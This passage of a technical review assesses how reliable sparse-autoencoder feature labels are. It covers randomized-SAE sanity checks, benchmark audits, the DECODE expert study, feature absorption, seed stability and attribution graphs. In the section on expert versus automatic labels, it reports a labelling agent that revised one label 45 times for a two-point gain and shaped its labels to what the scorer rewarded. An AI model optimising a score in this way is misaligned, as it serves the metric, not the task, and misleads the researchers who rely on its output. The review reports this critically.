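Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions keep their random starting values throughout training.
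- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, and training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE and judged each label on 50 passages that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 random passages that did not. For one common SAE design, label scores averaged 0.90 for the ordinary version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version (0.87 in the paper's abstract). Some features of the restricted SAEs had quite abstract labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

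The soft-frozen restriction is milder than it sounds. A direction that has moved as far as the rule allows from its starting value w₀ can be written as

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where u is any direction at right angles to w₀. It can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with whatever the model really represents, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE's encoder was also free to learn, and a detection test depends only on when a feature is active. When the researchers froze the encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. So label scores do drop when the activation pattern is random. They are much less sensitive to whether the feature's direction is one that the model uses.

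On two other tests, the ordinary SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons (recognizing a concept from a single feature) and 20 of 30 (editing facts). The researchers ran the label test only once per SAE, so it is unclear whether the 0.02 gap is real. They describe their results as a critique of how the field evaluates SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some active on 6% of samples and others on only about three in a million. They trained four SAE designs, each with a dictionary of exactly 3,200 features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. The data lacked the correlations found in real activations, so the percentages may not carry over.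 But if real SAEs behave similarly, many rare concepts will have no feature of their own, which better labelling cannot fix.

### An audit of the benchmark scores

These comparisons depend on benchmark scores, so the scores need checking too. Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He repeated each measure with different random seeds, tracked it as several SAEs trained, and, where possible, tested it on artificial data with known features.

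Two measures failed, neither of which uses labels. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. The test removes the SAE features most associated with the irrelevant attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. At its standard setting on the artificial data, it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. When it removed 500 features, better SAEs tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether removing a few features damages the classifier for one class more than those for related classes. At its standard setting, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how closely the SAE matched the true features. With 500 features removed, scores on both measures also fell as training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using them.

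The label score did better on repeatability. Over five runs on the same SAE, it averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two single runs would have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. But a judge who always answers "none" scores about 0.71 on this benchmark, so 0.839 is less than halfway from there to a perfect score. Chanin could not check the label score against known features, because the artificial data contains no text to describe. The score also did not reliably distinguish four variants of one SAE design once he accounted for random variation in training. Only seven of 34 measures did, and four of those measured reconstruction. Researchers can therefore measure the label score precisely, but nobody has shown that it tracks the quality of the underlying features.

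### Picking a few features out of thousands

Inspection usually ends with someone picking a handful of features out of thousands because they seem relevant, and this selection creates its own errors. If an investigator tests 32,000 irrelevant features for an association with some outcome at the usual 5% threshold, about 1,600 will pass by chance, and a few of those will probably have plausible labels.

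Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical remedy called knockoffs. For each real feature, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome. A regression then predicts the outcome from the real features and the copies together. If β_j is the weight of feature j and β̃_j the weight of its copy, the test statistic is

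$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of copies that win by a wide margin therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant features also won by that margin. For any margin t, let B(t) be the number of features that beat their copies by at least t, and L(t) the number that lose by at least t. The method finds the smallest t that satisfies the condition below, and selects the features that win by at least that much:

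$$\frac{1 + L(t)}{B(t)} \le q$$

Here q is the proportion of false discoveries that the investigator will accept on average.

Enkhbayar tried this on Pythia-70M with 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each marked positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, he kept the 512 with the highest average activity and set q to 0.1. The method selected 129 of these. At most 11 copies could have beaten their originals by the threshold margin, because a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

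Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations does not follow. The method limits false discoveries but not the number of relevant features it misses, and the regression may ignore a relevant feature that duplicates another. That limit also depends on how well the copies imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, which is a doubtful match for features that are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also kept only the most active features, which excluded most of the rare ones.

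Knockoffs also don't test the labels. A selected feature is associated with positive or negative reviews, but its label may still be wrong. The method needs a known outcome for every text, so it suits an investigator with a specific question better than one looking for unexpected patterns.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed human check so far. They built a visual tool for diagnosing labels, and three interpretability researchers used it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, the tool shows up to 20 activating passages, drawn evenly from four bands of activation strength, and three labels, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label has scores for fuzzing, detection and text-embedding similarity.

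The experts first compared pairs of similar features to look for arbitrary splits, such as one feature for words beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own feature. They then judged whether the labels matched the activating passages. Where the labels did not match, the experts decided whether the explainers had missed a pattern or the passages had none. A classifier trained on each expert's verdicts then categorized the remaining features. The table shows how many features each expert placed in each category by hand, with the total including the classifier's additions in brackets.

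| Verdict | Location of the fault | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | None | 41 (8,403) | 40 (7,567) | 61 (7,319) |
| Arbitrary split | Feature | 26 (57) | 16 (18) | 14 (42) |
| No coherent pattern | Feature | 16 (7,123) | 20 (7,369) | 25 (7,613) |
| Missed pattern in the wording | Label | 3 (70) | 6 (1,187) | 4 (820) |
| Missed context | Label | 2 (731) | 3 (243) | 2 (590) |

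By these totals, 45–51% of features are well explained, and incoherent features account for 84–89% of the failures. If that is right, better explainers would fix few of the bad labels, and most of the improvement would have to come from improving the SAE.

Kim and colleagues also tested replacing the experts' judgment with a rule based on the tool's default thresholds, mainly the average label score. They compared both against a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category by hand. The rule correctly identified only 10% of the incoherent features in this set and classed 58% as well explained, whereas the experts' results identified 67–87% of the incoherent features. The experts were stricter in general, recognizing 55–75% of the features categorized as well explained in the reference set, compared with 84% for the rule.

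The rule may have been too easy to pass. Its default threshold was an average score of 0.35, although Kim and colleagues give 0.5 as the chance level for each score. They chose 0.35 partly because it split the features into two groups of roughly similar size. A higher threshold would pass fewer incoherent features but also reject more good labels, so the 58% applies to this rule, not to label scores in general.

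The totals in the table are less reliable than they look. Each expert assigned final categories by hand to only 85 to 106 features, less than 1% of the dictionary. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy with macro-F1, which balances misses against false alarms within each category and then averages the categories with equal weight. The experts' own verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29, below the score-only rule's 0.36 on the full reference set. The tool deliberately sends ambiguous features to the experts, so the reference set is harder than average and may understate the classifier's accuracy elsewhere. For the same reason, the experts' counts don't represent the dictionary as a whole.

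The reference answers are also open to dispute. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged the 233 features, and the researcher then chose the final answers after reading the model's reasons. Kim and colleagues say these answers reflect one author's reading of the categories.

The evidence that features are at fault more often than labels is stronger than the evidence for the percentages. Among the failures that the experts identified by hand, the feature was at fault in 42 of 47, 36 of 45 and 39 of 45 cases. These counts don't depend on the classifier, but they do depend on which features the tool showed. Judging a hundred randomly drawn features by hand would give a more trustworthy overall figure, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

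### When experts' labels score worse than automatic ones

In a smaller check that did not involve a classifier, described in a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the labels that Paulo and colleagues' pipeline gave the first 50 features of a Gemma-2-2B SAE. They found that 19 labels (38%) did not meet their criteria. Only two of those were factually wrong. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described a feature's inputs when its main role was to predict the next token, and three were unclear or too long. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 26% to 52%.

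They then built an agent that could test its own hypotheses about a feature. It could steer the model, write sentences that should or should not activate the feature, and score and revise a draft label. They also asked human experts to label features with Neuronpedia's tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the labels from all three sources for 27 features.

| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding similarity | Average |
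|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Standard pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne summarize the result as 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for the pipeline. This exaggerates the gap, because the experts' figure is their detection score and the other two are averages over three scores. The detection scores are 58%, 81% and 85%, and the three-score averages are 68%, 82% and 84%. The experts come last on both measures, and they had the best label for only one of the 27 features.

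At least one of the low scores looks like a fault in the scoring. The pipeline's label for one feature was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label added "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. A careful judge using the expert's label would still accept every activating passage that fits the pipeline's label. The extra phrases would cause many false positives only if they were common in the inactive passages, which is unlikely. The judge probably had trouble applying the longer description.

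Another expert label described a feature as anticipating a next token related to applications. It scored 55%, while a pipeline label describing the feature's inputs scored 85.5%. If the expert was right about what the feature does, detection was the wrong test. A third expert label, which described a feature as responding to grammatical words used in non-standard ways, scored 30.5%, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne say this label was accurate in manual testing. A score that low means the judge was consistently wrong when using it, but the post does not establish whether the label or the judge caused the errors.

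The agent had an advantage over the experts because it could see its scores and revise its labels. It rewrote one feature's label 45 times to try to gain two points, without investigating the feature further. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its labels became more like the pipeline's in style because that style scored higher. It also rarely used steering, which could have revealed features that mainly affect the output, because the results did not improve its score.

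This suggests that the score is a poor measure of expert labels, but it does not show that the expert labels were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them better by criteria they had set themselves, and the post reports no blind comparison by other people. A fairer test would give each person one label, without saying where it came from, and ask them to predict the feature's activity on new passages.

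Parkhamchuk and Payne also report what they call weak evidence that feature quality limits all three methods. The best label averaged 91.6% for the five features most concentrated on a single token and 76.7% for the five most spread out. This fits the results from random networks, where features tied to one word were also the easiest to label. But the comparison doesn't show whether the spread-out features are incoherent or are coherent but hard to describe in a sentence.

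### How far annotators agree

If scores are unreliable, human judgment is the obvious alternative, but people also disagree about features. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For pairs of experts in the DECODE study, kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. They differed mainly in how strict they were about whether a feature was well explained or had no coherent pattern, which is also the distinction that matters most for the study's main result. Combining the three experts' results raised macro-F1 to 0.62, from about 0.4 for each alone. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's verdicts with human ones, and only 33 features had verdicts from more than one expert to vote on.

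Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) report higher agreement in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. Two experts sorted SAE features into categories of meaning and agreed on 84.2% of them (kappa 0.79), but both saw categories suggested by GPT-4o before deciding. If each had independently accepted the suggestion nine times out of ten, they would have agreed on at least 81% of features without reading any of the evidence. We therefore can't tell from the 84.2% figure how well two people would agree if they started from the activating passages alone.

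One of the three experts in the DECODE sessions read the explainers' agreed phrases before looking at the passages. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". The expert searched for that idea, found few matches and marked the label as inadequate, but later noticed wording such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The expert reversed two more verdicts in this way. The other two experts formed their own view from the passages first and showed no such pattern. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to judge new evidence in light of what one saw first.

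Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, and the second verdicts may have been correct. For example, "citation omitted" does mean that something is missing. But someone looking for a match to a suggested label can often find one, especially when the label is broad. Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show the activating passages first and reveal the labels only after the reader has formed a view. Someone who finds a feature by searching for its label can't work in that order.

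## Does a label pick out one feature with one meaning?

A feature labeled "plural nouns" may have other meanings, share its label with other features, or divide the concept with them. It may also be unexpectedly inactive on some plural nouns because a more specific feature is active in its place, which researchers call absorption. A reader who sees the label on an active feature will probably assume that the feature has no other meaning, that no other feature has this meaning, and that the feature is active on every plural noun.

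### One feature with several meanings

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the output of gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns a whole text into a single vector. One feature was active on a list of mathematical transforms, a passage about electrical transformers, a description of Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* and a question about the robots in the Transformers franchise. The label "transform" would look reasonable on most of these passages, but the feature mixes several concepts. An SAE with 131,072 features had separate features for the word "transform", the franchise, the electrical device and sequences of geometric operations. The mixing therefore came from the first SAE's small size, and no single label could have fixed it.

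*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents PRISM, a method that gives each feature five labels instead of one. It samples 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts. If the five labels resemble one another, the feature probably has one meaning. Earlier work at OpenAI had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

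To test the labels, the researchers generated texts about each labelled concept and measured how often the feature was more active on them than on control texts. Guessing would score about 0.5. The table compares PRISM with a single label from an older method.

| Units tested | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average of five | Older method, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
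| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first row flatters PRISM, which has five attempts while the older method has one. When Kopf and colleagues reassigned PRISM's labels to the wrong GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The gain from 0.65 to 0.85 is real evidence that at least one of the five labels usually describes something the neuron responds to, but the average PRISM label is no better than the older single label. (A later section covers the claim that neurons have only a few meanings.)

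SAE features show no sign of a gain, possibly because they have fewer meanings to separate. PRISM's five labels were most alike for Gemma Scope features, which fits this explanation. The test may also be poorly suited to sparse features, because the scoring formula, as printed, counts a tie as a failure, and a sparse feature will often tie by being inactive on both texts.

The five labels could also differ because they are poor guesses, so the method needs a human check. So far, one of the paper's co-authors has labelled the clusters of six features without seeing Gemini's labels. The co-author rated how mixed each feature was, and these ratings correlated highly with the automatic score, but six features are too few for a firm conclusion.

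### Several features under one label

A label can be true of a feature and still not identify it, because it is equally true of others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision and measures it in bits. Picking out one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits. If n_a features carry the label a, someone who reads that label still needs log₂ n_a bits. On average, the labels therefore supply

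$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a$$

In a set of eight features, four might be labelled "plural nouns" while the other four each have a unique label. Identifying one feature chosen at random from the eight takes 3 bits. Half of the time, its label is "plural nouns", which leaves four candidates, or 2 bits unresolved. The other half of the time, the label identifies the feature. On average, the label provides 2 of the 3 bits and leaves 1 unresolved.

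McCann applied the formula to 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. These features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" alone was on 101 features. The labels supplied 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed, and the missing 2.85 bits amount to about seven equally likely candidates. (McCann's counts for the two models, 470 and 277 with one duplicate, add up to 746 rather than 722. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to change the picture.)

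The sample was far from random, though. The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), in which Marks, Rager and colleagues searched for the features with the largest causal effect on particular behaviours. Four of their tasks tested subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "do" and "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". Another involved a classifier that had learned to use gender as a shortcut for profession. They also studied behaviours that a clustering program had found. A search for features that make a model choose a plural verb will naturally find many features for plural nouns.

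The choice of tasks greatly inflated the ambiguity. McCann lists the 15 most common labels, and all of them concern grammatical number or gender. They cover 326 of the 722 features and, by the formula above, account for about 2.2 of the 2.85 unresolved bits. If the other 396 features had been the whole sample, their labels would have left only about 1.1 of 8.6 bits unresolved, or roughly two candidates per label. Even so, 267 of those 396 features (67%) share a label with another feature.

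McCann's method also misses some collisions, because it only matches identical wording. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three different labels. McCann expects automatic labels to collide even more often than the hand-written ones but did not test this. The hand-written labels average three words and automatic ones are often longer, so automatic labels may share exact wording less often even if their meanings overlap as much.

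Whether a shared label causes harm depends on how it is used. The "plural nouns" features occur in 18 combinations of layer and model component. Information persists from layer to layer, so some of these features may represent the same concept in successive layers, and a reader usually knows which layer a feature is in. But location doesn't distinguish the ten features labelled "she", which are all in the same layer and component.

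Marks and colleagues did not need to tell similar features apart when they tried to stop a classifier from using gender. They inspected 67 features by hand and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. It didn't matter how many of the 55 features deserved the same label, because the researchers wanted to remove them all. But a shared label would cause a serious mistake if an investigator switched off one of ten "she" features, saw no change and concluded that the model ignored gender.

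Some repeats also hide real differences. The labellers' notes on the "plural nouns" features record that some were active in algebra, some in scientific text and some in several languages, while others predicted "are" or "were". The short label drops all of this. McCann therefore proposes discrimination scoring, which tests whether a label separates a feature f from its closest neighbours:

1. Find the k features whose activating texts overlap most with those of f.
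2. For each neighbour g, sample texts t⁺ on which f is active and g is not, and texts t⁻ on which g is active and f is not.
3. Give a judge the label of f, and ask how likely f is to be active on each text.
4. Count how often the judge rates t⁺ above t⁻.

If J is the judge's rating, the score is

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

Suppose f is active on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in recipes. With the label "plural nouns", the judge can only guess, and the score is about 0.5. With "plural nouns in algebra", it should be close to 1. McCann suggests using eight neighbours with four pairs of texts each, or 64 ratings per feature, which is feasible. McCann did not run the test, so this work doesn't show how typical labels would score.

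McCann also argues that ordinary detection tests cannot reveal a collision. The proof covers two features with the same label and identical activity on the test passages, which must get the same score. But this is the least worrying kind of collision, because the passages give no evidence that the features differ. In the algebra example, the label is too broad for both features, and both would score lower on a detection test with enough plural nouns among its inactive passages. The practical advantage of discrimination scoring is that it selects passages on which similar features differ, which random sampling would rarely find for a rare concept.

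McCann's alternative, which requires less computation, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems less useful because a perfectly accurate label would lose points whenever another feature had the same label, and a trivial change of wording would restore them.

### Split concepts and absorption

Splitting is the reverse of collision, with several features each covering part of one concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that has one feature for tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens beginning with a capital "L". They detect splits by training a classifier to recognize the first letter from a limited number of features. If one extra feature raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of the split.

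They consider this kind of split fairly harmless, because both halves are easy to identify and an investigator may even prefer them separate. The DECODE experts' "sta" and "state" features are a less natural split. In either case, someone who mistakes one part for the whole will underestimate how often the model uses the concept.

Absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma-2-2B SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" correctly. A separate feature for "short" was active instead. The "starts with S" component of its direction was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount.

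Switching off the "short" feature affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction beforehand. Both labels are therefore incomplete. "Starts with S" has an unexpected exception, and "short" omits the spelling information that the feature also carries.

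The cause is the pressure to keep few features active. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the meaning of "short" by a direction w, both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation is x = s + w, and an SAE can reproduce it perfectly in two ways:

$$x = 1\cdot s + 1\cdot w \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{s+w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first way needs two active features with a total activity of 2. The second needs one feature with an activity of about 1.41, so its penalty is smaller whether training penalizes the number of active features or their total activity. But the second way only works if the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short", because otherwise the s component would be counted twice.

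Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which they knew the true features. When four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5% of samples, occurred only alongside another, present in 25%. The SAE's version of the broader feature did not activate when the narrower one was present, so it missed a fifth of the samples that contained the broader feature.

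The team found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only clear cases in which a single feature takes the main feature's place, so it probably understates the problem. When more features were allowed to be active, the first-letter features missed fewer words but gave more false alarms.

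Labels written from top-activating examples can't reveal absorption, because those examples show only where the feature is active. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that is active on 95% of such words and misses an arbitrary 5%. Within the model the 5% isn't arbitrary, because the gaps occur where a more specific feature exists. A feature labelled "deception" could therefore be active on most deception but inactive on one familiar type. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude from splitting and absorption that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent.

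Peng and colleagues give some reason to hope that larger dictionaries can fix this. As the SAE grew, they tracked the feature that best detected words beginning with "a" and measured how often it was active on words starting with particular pairs of letters.

| Features in the SAE | Active on "ab" words | Active on "ap" words | Active on "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
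| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed the general one. At the largest size, the general feature existed alongside the specific ones. The larger SAEs could also use more features per text, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many, so excessive sparsity may matter more than size. Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing size or sparsity would not be enough to solve the problem. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Chanin's team used activations for single tokens inside language models, with dictionaries of up to 65,000 features in the main tests, while Peng's team used vectors for whole texts.

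### Do the same features return in another training run?

If a label names something the model uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should learn the same feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

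By this rule, two SAEs with about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. An earlier post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, had reported about 53% in a similar experiment. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Features that recurred in more runs had better label scores on average, but some features that did not recur also had good labels. One label, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. The feature's partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated. The label may describe its feature well, but someone using the other SAE would not have found that feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE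 gives a useful breakdown of the activations rather than a complete list of the model's true features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They required a close match only in the decoder direction. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. An older SAE design with a penalty on total activity had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

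Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The stable features also had higher detection scores. Labels for unstable features more often describe fragments of words. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of labels for stable features. From the labels alone, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy, so a reader may get some warning from a label that its feature is unstable.

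But unstable features are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs jointly cover much the same region of activation space, although the individual directions differ. Similarly, any position on a flat map can be described using north–south and east–west axes or using two diagonals, and the terrain gives no reason to prefer either pair. Labels for two different sets of features could both be accurate even if the model uses neither set as its units. The researchers reproduced this behaviour with artificial data but say that it may not explain every unstable feature.

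Recurrence also distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than label scores do. In a version of GPT-2 with random weights, most features did not recur. Recurrence is evidence about the feature but not about its label, because a feature with several meanings could recur in every run and keep the same misleading label.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAE features are more stable than these results suggest. They start from the assumption that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few present in any text. They prove that under certain conditions an SAE with m features will recover the atomic feature i if it is common enough:

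$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

Here p_i is the share of texts in which feature i is present, C is a constant, and the features are numbered from most to least common. The sum is the combined frequency of all features except the m most common. As the dictionary grows, this sum shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features.

The theory predicts that features of small SAEs should reappear in larger ones, and the team tested this on two embedding models. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero, so similarity between the texts does not explain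 the overlap between SAEs.

These results conflict less with the seed experiments than they appear to. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is fewer than 3,000 features, or about 2% of the largest dictionary, so the test provides little evidence about the many finer features that a large SAE adds. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap between small SAEs than between large ones. Peng and colleagues also have not yet tested the residual streams of language models, the source of many of the labels people inspect.

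Peng's and Gerasimov's teams found that common features recur more reliably than rare ones, but Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relationship, with some frequently active features missing from other runs. Someone studying a rare concept therefore has reason to train a second SAE with a different seed, if resources allow, and check whether a matching feature appears before relying heavily on the label.

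## Do labels on groups of features hold up?

A group label can fail because the features do not belong together or because the name does not fit them. Researchers use group labels mostly to read attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that contributed to one output. The groups hide the individual features in these graphs, so mistakes in grouping or naming are hard to notice.

### From "Dallas" to "say Austin"

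Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They start with a replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that contain a model's neurons. For one prompt, the program then fixes the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The rest of the computation can then be treated as linear, and the direct effect of a source s on a target t is

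$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and a_t is the activation of another feature or the model's score for an output token. If a feature has an activation of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the score for "Austin", the feature contributes 2. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), computes these effects for every active feature, every input token and the "error nodes", which stand for activity that the transcoders fail to reproduce. The graph describes only one prompt and does not show why the model attended to the tokens it did.

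Even a short factual prompt gives a large attribution graph, usually with 600 to 5,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, according to *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). Researchers discard the features with little influence on the output and merge the rest by hand into supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that this takes one to two hours per graph. An early post about one automatic method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes several days of printing out activations and annotating them by hand.

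The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A model could answer "Austin" by first recalling Texas, or by having learned that Dallas and Austin go together. In the annotated graph, features for "Dallas" feed a group labelled "Texas". The word "capital" feeds a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely as the next word. Both groups feed "say Austin", which makes "Austin" more likely. Arora and colleagues report very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B.

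The individual features are less tidy than the groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* lists features from Gemma-2-2B's graph for this prompt. One is active on Texas and its place names, and clearly belongs under "Texas". Another is active on "capital" in texts about loans and investment. A third responds to cities from Chicago to Mumbai, and a fourth promotes the word "governor". Someone has to decide whether to add each of these to a group, give it its own group or leave it out.

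The public hand-made version of this graph keeps 21 of 1,182 features, in five groups. Birardi and Paulo calculate that 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through those groups. The labels may describe that part well, but most of the influence passes outside the labeled groups.

### Grouping by inputs and outputs

ADAG, which Arora and colleagues published in April 2026, forms and labels groups without a person. It can work with any kind of feature, but they ran it mainly on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B:

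1. Build graphs for a set of similar prompts, such as questions about the capitals of many states, and keep the neurons that contribute most to the five likeliest output tokens.
2. Give each neuron an attribution profile for each prompt. One list records how much each input token drove the neuron, and another records how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the five output tokens.
3. Measure how similar the profiles of every two neurons are.
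4. Divide the neurons into groups by spectral clustering, which treats similarities as links in a network and cuts where the links are weak. The researchers choose the number of groups.
5. Average the profiles in each group. An explainer describes the inputs and outputs separately, a judge tries to predict the profiles from each description, and the best-scoring descriptions survive. Another language model shortens them to a label of one to three words.

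For step 3, let p be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists on prompt c, and q that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The overall similarity is the average harmonic mean over the set C of prompts in which both neurons appear:

$$S = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{2\,p_c\,q_c}{p_c+q_c}$$

The harmonic mean of p and q is high only if both values are high. Two neurons with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 get 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If two neurons' output effects point in opposite directions, q is zero and so is the harmonic mean.

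To test the descriptions separately from the grouping, the researchers used eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question. An expert and a language model described each group from the same evidence. The table shows the simulation scores, calculated here on attribution profiles instead of activations.

| Group | Inputs, model | Inputs, human | Outputs, model | Outputs, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
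| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
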